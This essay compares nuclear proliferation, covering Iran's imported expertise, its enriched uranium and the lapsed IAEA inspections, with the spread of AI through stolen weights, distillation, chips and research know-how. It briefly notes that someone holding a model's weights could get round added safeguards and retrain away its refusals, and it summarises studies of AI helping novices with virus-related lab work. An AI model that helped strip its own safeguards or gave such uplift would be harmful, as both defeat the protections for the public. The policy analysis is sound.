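Iran appears to have gained some of its weapons skill from a foreigner. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) recounts the IAEA's 2002–2015 investigation of Iran's covert nuclear work. In November 2011 the agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran with experiments relevant to a nuclear weapon. A member state had told the agency that the expert had spent much of his career in his own country's weapons programme.

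Newspapers identified him as a former Soviet weapons scientist. The agency concluded that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, ostensibly to help with a civilian industrial process, and that he also gave lectures. He told a Russian newspaper that he was not a nuclear physicist.

If the agency's account is right, Iran was probably trying to import tacit skill. Iranian scientists could have read the expert's published papers without him, but a long stay would have let him watch their experiments and correct their mistakes. Some of what he taught may have been explicit knowledge that was hard to find, and the agency did not try to distinguish between the two.

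The case also shows how easily outsiders can miss a transfer of know-how. Moody wrote in 1997 that the open literature contained no confirmed case of a Russian weapon designer helping another country, but by then this expert had apparently been in Iran for about a year. The Iranians he taught kept their skills after he left. Some of them may have died in 2025, but others could have passed on what they learned.

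### Whether bombs can destroy knowledge

Iranian officials say the attacks cannot remove what their scientists know. *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science*, published by the state broadcaster PressTV in September 2026, made this claim and reported an official's vow that Iran would not abandon its peaceful programme despite attacks on its facilities and scientists. Iran has an obvious interest in persuading its enemies that more bombing would be pointless.

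However, some of Iran's opponents largely agree. In Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026), Vilan said that Iran still had the necessary expertise, some centrifuges and about 450 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. He said that destroying any single component would not make the programme disappear. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran expert at the European Council on Foreign Relations, likewise said that "the capability is largely still there".

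The claim that bombs cannot destroy knowledge is most convincing for enrichment. Iran's engineers would not have to repeat all the mistakes they made in the 19 years before their first complete cascade. They were running plants until June 2025, so their skills are recent. Those skills will fade if the engineers have nowhere to practise, but MacKenzie and Spinardi thought losing such skills completely might take two generations.

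Weaponisation skills may be easier to lose. If Iran has had no organised weapons programme since 2003, its specialists have had little chance to practise since then. Killing some of them would have sped up a loss of skill that was already under way. A younger team could use any surviving documents but might still have to rediscover much of what the veterans knew.

Bombing can also make a government more determined to use the knowledge it has left, as Israel's 1981 raid apparently did in Iraq. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said in July 2026 that the dominant voices in Iran now called nuclear weapons "a necessity". Danny Citrinowicz, who once led the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, thought the strikes had not fundamentally changed Iran's motivation. In his view, its leaders see a bomb as their best protection against another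 attack.

### Material or expertise

Most officials now worry more about the uranium than about the surviving scientists. Ynet called the fate of the stock of uranium enriched to 60% the biggest unanswered question, and Shine warned that Iran could reach nuclear weapons capability within weeks if it kept that stock and continued to run advanced centrifuges. By "capability", Shine probably meant enough weapons-grade uranium, since US agencies thought a finished weapon would take about a year.

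This concern is justified because Iran has already done almost all the work needed to enrich its 60% uranium to weapons grade, so even a few surviving centrifuges could finish the process. The uranium will also keep for as long as Iran wants, whereas scientists retire and lose their skills. If Iran handed the uranium over, its engineers would have to rebuild a much larger enrichment industry before they could make a bomb, and other governments would have more time to notice.

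But material may also attract attention because it is easier to describe. The IAEA can report a stockpile of 440.9 kg, but nobody can publish a comparable count of the Iranians who can build a reliable centrifuge. Agahi argues that killing individual scientists leaves intact the scientific system that trained them. Over ten years, that system may matter more than the present stockpile because it could produce another one.

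Iran's uranium is dangerous mainly because the country has people who know how to enrich it and may know how to make it into a weapon. Libya had far more natural uranium than it needed for a bomb but never built one. Removing Iran's stockpile would therefore delay a first Iranian weapon more than anything else would, but it would not provide the lasting protection that some people hoped the bombing would bring.

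### What inspectors can no longer see

These judgments are less certain than they were before the war because inspectors have not visited the bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to verify Iran's for 17 months.

By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to all the undamaged facilities except a power station in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. The new campaign then stopped their work, and in the following months they inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

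Iran and the West blame each other for the lack of inspections. In September, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), that the IAEA had "lost all visibility" over the HEU and that no technical or safety reason prevented inspections. In November, they accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

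Iran replied that inspections could not resume while the US president was threatening further attacks. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also fears that others could misuse information about its programme. That fear is understandable after two bombing campaigns, but the IAEA insists that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations.

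In June 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning an unbroken record of where it is and how much there is (IAEA, 2026). If they return and find less than 440.9 kg, they may not be able to tell whether bombs scattered the rest or someone hid it. Inspectors in South Africa had intact buildings and many years of operating records, and they still took a long time to resolve an apparent discrepancy.

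The gap in knowledge about Iran's centrifuges began before the war. Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the agency says it will never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made and kept (IAEA, 2025). Analysts therefore have no known total from which to subtract the machines that the bombs destroyed.

Expertise is even harder to assess from outside. Safeguards do not measure it directly, but inspectors who visit a workshop can see whether the staff are busy and the machines work. Satellite images show only vehicles and new roofs. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests that its intelligence agencies also lack information.

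## AI model weights as the dangerous transfer

Governments that want to control powerful artificial intelligence (AI), like those trying to slow a nuclear programme, have to work out which transfer would help a newcomer most. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers also need computing power to train and run models, and people who know how to build them. The weights are the easiest of these to move because they are just a very large computer file.

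Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models. Others keep their best models closed, storing the weights on computers they control and letting customers use the models over the internet.

### What a copy of the weights provides

Someone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can use the model almost at once, without repeating the training or understanding how the model works. They can use it in secret, and its maker cannot cut off their access.

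Someone who steals a model's weights may avoid some of the maker's protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If a company can add such safeguards to a finished model, a thief who took only the weights might get the model without them. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training.

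Running a large model still takes hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. Suppose that each weight takes up one byte and that one AI chip can hold 280 billion bytes. A single working copy would then need at least 10 chips:

2,800 billion ÷ 280 billion = 10

A small company could afford to rent that many chips, but it would need far more to serve millions of customers or run thousands of copies at once. It would also need software to spread the work across the chips, and engineers to keep everything running. Much of that software is free for a popular open-weight model. Someone who stole a closed model might have to write some of it, because the company that made the model may have designed it around its own systems.

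The weights alone do not enable anyone to train the next model, because they do not include the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments. When the original developer moves on to a better model, the thief still has the old one. A state that receives HEU but has no enrichment plant likewise cannot make more, but it uses up the HEU, whereas a model can be run indefinitely.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

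AI model weights are more like a finished product than a bomb design. Libya could do nothing with the warhead designs it obtained, because a design only tells engineers what to make. With weights, engineers have already made the model, so a recipient can use it without any of the skill that went into making it.

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is a closer comparison to model weights, because a state that receives it doesn't have to enrich uranium itself. But inspectors may notice when HEU goes missing, whereas copying model weights leaves the original file intact, so the owner may never find out. Nobody can count the copies afterwards, and a thief who returns one may have kept another. Switzerland had the same problem with the Tinner family's weapon designs, but those were useful only to a buyer with fissile material and engineers.

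The comparison with HEU can also make weights sound more dangerous than they are. Most people who download a model want help with ordinary work. A person who wants to use one to do harm may still be unable to because they lack something else, such as laboratory equipment.

### Protecting the weights

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published what was probably the first systematic study of how to secure model weights. The researchers called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because they result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. They estimated which attacks were feasible for different kinds of attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded governments,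 and then defined five levels of security.

The grading is useful because "secure" means little unless a company says against whom. Measures that keep out a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence agency. The standard also has to be higher than for many other secrets, because the company cannot undo even a single theft.

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study, was more worried about future models than about those available in 2024. He told VentureBeat that it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. His forecast was good, at least about how governments would see the models. By September 2026, US security agencies were publicly warning that foreign companies were extracting the abilities of American models.

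Keeping weights secret is also less useful if others can rebuild the model from public information. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of this for specialised biology models. Some developers withhold some information about such models, partly to prevent misuse. AISI expects general AI systems to get better at filling in what is missing, which could undermine that precaution.

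### Distillation as a partial transfer

A rival can obtain some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and use them to train another, usually smaller, model. The technique is common and legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distillation on an "industrial scale". The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it made developing a leading model much faster and cheaper.

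China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times).

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI models catch up with American ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article republished by AsiaOne, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data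 and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since a US official may prefer to attribute China's progress to copying, and people close to Chinese developers may want credit for their work.

One of the papers Reuters found describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used distillation in 2024 to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model that Alibaba had already built. They selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. So few examples could improve particular skills but could not have produced a capable model from scratch. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

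The campaigns the US agencies describe were far larger, so this experiment does not settle the dispute. But AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. So distillation seems to help most where a company already has good engineers and its own model, much as foreign advice helped Iraq's centrifuge team more than Libya's.

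American companies are now trying to stop distillation, and their efforts might eventually show how much distillation mattered. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But Washington is also tightening its restrictions on chips, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any lag.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

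The gap between the best open-weight and closed models roughly indicates how long a stolen model would stay ahead of what anyone can download. On an index of ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This lag was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for cybersecurity. An independent analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found that the size of the lag depended on whether the test questions were public.

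| Source | What it measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |

The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can train a model on questions like the published ones, deliberately or not. Even so, all these figures are under a year, and for many purposes the difference hardly matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same programming tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. Few businesses would gain much from stealing a model when they can download one nearly as good.

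The best argument against treating model weights as the most dangerous transfer is that they can quickly become outdated. Highly enriched uranium will work as well in thirty years as it does today, but a model that was the best in the world in January may be ordinary by the end of the year. A government that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep stealing weights or learn to train models itself.

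A model loses its lead when better ones come out, but it keeps its abilities. If it can help someone attack a computer network, it can still do so later, although defenders may have improved by then. A theft could also matter more than the averages suggest if the stolen model was stronger than any its maker had released.

Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can study how a model works, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Businesses can adapt it to their needs and don't depend on one supplier's prices. But a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights cannot take them back, whereas a company that only sells access can restrict that access. Whether to publish therefore depends mainly on what the model can do and whether similar models are already available.

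### Whether a model can pass on tacit skill

A model can write a computer program by itself, so its user may need little programming skill. But a person usually still has to do laboratory work by hand. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI will help would-be makers of biological weapons a great deal if the hard part is finding information, but less if it is physical work that depends on feel and judgment.

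AI clearly helps on written tests. In early 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with AI were roughly four times as accurate as those without it on biology tasks that can be done on a computer, though only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks.

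The results in the laboratory were much less impressive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. Both could search the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without some of their usual safety filters. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

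With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if people learn manual work partly by watching others do it.

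*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the records and found that the AI models had often given the beginners wrong advice, so lack of practice was not their only problem. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before doing the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen the right materials, but the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part was up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

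The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so others might not have done as well with the same advice. But it now seems likely that bad information caused a good part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect a new trial could find a larger benefit.

The British government's tests had already shown more benefit from AI. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarised two years of testing, found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a feasible plan does not show that a novice could carry it out, but the institute also said that beginners in its internal studies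 had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting.

Beginners usually get that kind of troubleshooting from an experienced colleague. With a model that could diagnose why the British lasers or the Iranian centrifuges were failing, the builders could have learned the cause from a single sentence, but a machinist would still have needed years of hands-on practice.

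Models still seem weaker on the judgment that experts find hard to explain. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested them on real laboratory procedures and found they did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from evidence, but worse when a task required a sense of which approach an expert would prefer. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) made a similar complaint. One said AI could help with small pieces of an experiment but could not plan a whole one, because it did not know how the laboratory was set up.

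The protection that tacit knowledge provides depends on the skill a task requires. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. They argue that people who treat these skills as a single barrier overestimate how much it protects them. Their point resembles the objection that a crude nuclear weapon takes less skill than a refined one, although a beginner's laboratory is far easier to obtain than fissile material.

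Automated equipment could also reduce the manual skill needed. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI systems turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments. The user needs much less practical expertise, but people had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and step in when equipment failed. Someone with only the model weights would lack the laboratory, the chemicals and the staff.

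## Computing power and training know-how as limits on building AI

To train a model's successor, a developer needs data, compute, algorithms (the methods that turn data and compute into a model) and people who can make them work together, so a copy of the model's weights is not enough. Governments can find and count computer chips far more easily than ideas or skill, so many plans for slowing the spread of AI start with chips, much as nuclear inspectors start with uranium and plutonium.

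### Chips as AI's fissile material

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest input to AI to control. A data centre that trains leading models is hard to hide, since it holds tens of thousands of specialised chips and in 2024 could already use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. The owner of a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone who has downloaded a research paper can copy it. Officials can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

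The researchers also rated the other inputs, and the finished model, on these properties.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements about how easily a government could control each input, and they do not show which one a newcomer lacks.

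In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and their recipient, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its own location by timing signals from known landmarks, then shut down if someone had moved it to the wrong country. The plan is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

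Hendrycks and his co-authors support their focus on chips by citing a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But companies that can afford the most chips can also hire the best researchers and buy the best data, so the correlation does not show how much chips would help a buyer who had neither.

### Where the comparison fails

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Sastry and colleagues concede this in an appendix, where they liken a data centre to an enrichment plant and the data it processes to the uranium. A bomb uses up its HEU, but a chip that has trained one model can train another. A state that obtains chips can therefore keep producing models, provided it has people who can use them. Libya obtained centrifuges but had too few people with the skills to use them.

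Unlike fissile material, chips also lose value as manufacturers release better ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that the total computing power of those shipments doubled. A regulator would have to keep revising how much each chip counts.

Enriched uranium has only a few uses, but the same AI chips can run a customer service chatbot, a drug discovery programme or a cyberattack. An inspector therefore learns much less about the owner's intentions from finding a large data centre than from finding a secret enrichment plant.

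Customers can also rent chips over the internet, so a company can train a model in a foreign data centre without importing anything. A rule that covers only shipments would not stop it. But the data centre's owner can cut off a customer at any time, while a uranium supplier has no such control after delivery. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that chips are more manageable than uranium because manufacturers can build security mechanisms into them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such features would reduce smuggling without ending it.

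The small number of suppliers is the best reason to think that chip controls could work. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making chips depend on a single company. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so advanced chipmaking is unlikely to spread as easily as Kemp thinks the basic centrifuge has. But chip design has become less concentrated. In 2024 Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre chips of its type, but Broadcom now ships hundreds of thousands of Google's chips a quarter, and the Chinese company Huawei designs its own.

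### Export controls and smuggling

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. What Chinese companies have built since gives some indication of the effect. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

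This is consistent with the controls working, but a single site is weak evidence about a whole country. Looking at one site leaves out chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in or rented abroad, and nobody knows how much China would have built without the controls. The best Chinese models also trail American ones by only months. If Chinese developers have far less compute, skill, distillation or both must make up for much of the difference.

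Chip smuggling is hard to measure because successful smuggling goes unreported. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than uranium, since they are not radioactive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a company in Singapore might buy chips under a valid licence and then send them on to China. The paperwork would look correct, and only a visit to the data centre would show that the chips were gone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want more enforcement officers, and cameras that reveal tampering.

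Sastry and colleagues point out that controls also give China a reason to develop a supply chain without American parts. Nuclear export controls had a similar effect. They delayed states that had to develop centrifuges themselves, but those that succeeded no longer depended on foreign suppliers.

### Getting more from the same chips

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same ability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress", because much of the improvement comes from better data. Researchers often combine it with hardware in a single measure:

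effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

A developer whose methods become twice as efficient is in the same position as one who has bought twice as many chips.

This is a problem for any fixed limit on compute. As an illustration, suppose that a government bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months. Two years contain three halvings:

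10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25.

After two years, a developer could use an eighth of the compute to match the ability of a model trained at the limit, without breaking any rule.

The 8-month figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two other estimates, which give halving times of 6 and 7½ months. These three estimates are close, but other methods give very different answers. The table applies four estimates to the same hypothetical limit. Two of them come from experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026).

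| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute that matches a 10^26 limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (small models, 2019–2025) | 1.6 times | 4 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2012–2023) | 2.1 times | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2012–2023) | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's best guess (all stages of training) | 10 times | 1 × 10^24 |

Epoch AI's article gives an 80% range of 2 to 50 times a year. At the top of that range, 4 × 10^22 operations would be enough after two years, 1/2,500 of the limit. The range is so wide partly because few developers publish how much compute they use, and partly because models can do well on tests without being equally useful in practice. But progress has clearly been fast. One small OpenAI model did much better than GPT-3, released in 2020, on a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute.

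### Gains that appear only at large scale

To find out where the gains had come from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements raised training efficiency by a factor of less than two. Together, the improvements raised it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

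The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was different because its advantage grew with scale. A transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that the previous design needed to reach a modest score, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. The researchers extended this trend to the large models of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. They attributed 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and to a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data. For small models, they estimated a total gain of less than 100 times.

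If this is right, a company with few chips benefits much less from a published algorithm than a company with many. A limit on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that was expected to weaken the limit. Developers could not use ideas that work best at large scale, and might not recognise them, since they can look unimpressive in a small test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which automated researchers produce a leap in the quality of algorithms. Even then, AI would not improve without limit until developers had enough compute to use the new algorithms.

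However, the argument relies on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that none of the experiments used more than about 10^18 operations, while the conclusions concern models trained with up to 10^23. It also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

Patel and Han's experiment supports the explanation based on data. They trained models using different combinations of published recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes only 3.7 times. These gains appeared at a very small scale, so a limit on chips would not have prevented them. But Patel and Han suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, because they can learn from almost anything.

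### What developers know that others do not

Patel and Han think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use large amounts of compute. As a training run grows, the calculations can become unstable, the chips can run out of memory, and the run can become too slow to finish. Much research has gone into solving these problems. This work resembles going from a few good centrifuges to a plant that runs for months, and a buyer with a new data centre would face the same problems.

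Some of this knowledge seems to be tacit. Before training starts, researchers choose settings such as how quickly the model's weights change, and Patel and Han call this tuning "a fine art". Gundlach and colleagues found one older training method nearly impossible to use beyond a certain point. Specialists had long considered that method inferior for transformers, until another group found settings that made it almost as good. A newcomer could read about such a method, choose poor settings and wrongly conclude that it did not work.

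Other knowledge is explicit but secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks a competitor could learn something valuable just by reading a report, but they don't show how much time a rival would have saved, because the company also has commercial reasons to be cautious. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that such secrets could considerably slow smaller developers, although those developers would still benefit from whatever the whole field shares.

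AI models can now provide some of the know-how. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

Models have done less well at inventing new methods. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do AI research without internet access, none produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. A newcomer with a good model could therefore get a lot of help with known techniques, but probably could not use it to rediscover a leading company's best secrets. Newer models may soon make that possible.

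Hiring a rival's staff may be the quickest way to acquire its know-how. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and an engineer can remember several of them without taking any documents. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a well-known example of what experienced people can do. But they also needed a great deal of compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

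### Restricting chips or research as well

A treaty could limit only the computing power used to train and run models, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes, or it could limit research too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would limit both. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI that greatly surpasses people at every mental task, because they think it could cause human extinction.

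The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. Enforcing this would require keeping track of a very large number of chips. The Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of about 2 million H100s, enough for 125,000 groups of that size.

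Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because they doubt that limits on chips would last. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the 10^24 limit with a run small enough to need no approval. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to train such a model. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer brought roughly two years' worth of progress at once.

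*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from an economic model of two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. As the supply of compute grows, a country that cheats needs less time to catch up with the most advanced systems built before the pause, so the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The figures depend on invented inputs, but the mechanism is plausible.

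Verifying a ban on research would be much harder than counting chips. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including interviews, auditors inside companies and automated checks of computer code, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising for finding secret projects. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make verification easier. But Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half the innovations in two leading open models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more computing power, so inspectors would have a better chance of catching violators at that stage.

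The most serious objection to policing research is that governments could use it to spy on scientists and suppress legitimate work. Scher acknowledges this risk, and Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary. They would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but it is often hard to predict what research will lead to, so officials would have to make many doubtful decisions.

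Past attempts to control ideas are not encouraging. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method that became widely used. Sastry and colleagues also worry that restrictions on ideas would hold back people who obey the law and leave others free to continue. The closest precedent for such restrictions is the American secrecy law on nuclear weapon designs, but the Livermore physicists worked out a design from public sources. Far fewer people also have an ordinary reason to study bomb design than to study machine learning.

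Whether research restrictions are worth these drawbacks depends heavily on how much compute further gains require, which is disputed. If most gains need large amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, limits on chips would already slow algorithmic progress, and there would be less reason to restrict research. If small teams can keep making large gains with better data, limits on chips alone would soon fail.

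### Which input would help whom

The value of chips or know-how depends on what the recipient already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer needs 3 years to obtain enough chips and 4 years to build a skilled team, and can do both at once. Training a competitive model then takes 1 year:

total = max(chips, skill) + training.

| Recipient (invented numbers) | No help | Given chips | Given a skilled team |
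|---|---|---|---|
| Has chips but little skill | 5 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Has skill but few chips | 4 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| Has neither | 5 years | 5 years | 4 years |

A rich government that has bought a data centre but has few engineers is limited by know-how. More chips would not help it train a model, just as ordering 10,000 centrifuges did not help Libya run one. But it has an option that Libya lacked, which is to download an open-weight model and run it on its chips. It might also be able to hire experienced people, although they would need time to form a working team.

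Chinese developers are closest to the second position. They have plenty of skilled engineers, but the Horinger estimate suggests they have much less compute than their American rivals. More chips would probably help them more than anything else, so export controls make the most sense against this kind of competitor. But the table exaggerates the effect, because a skilled team with too few chips can still train smaller models and make its methods more efficient.

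A small state or a terrorist group usually has neither the computing power nor the know-how to train a leading AI model. Chips would not be enough without expertise, and a few experts would still need an expensive data centre. The easiest option is to use a model that someone else has trained, which takes far fewer chips than training one. Controls on large data centres would do little to prevent that.

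These answers would change if AI models could do most AI research. Scher expects developers would then need only compute, because they could copy a model that does the work of a skilled team. More chips would help all three recipients, including the one with no engineers, as long as it could obtain such a model.
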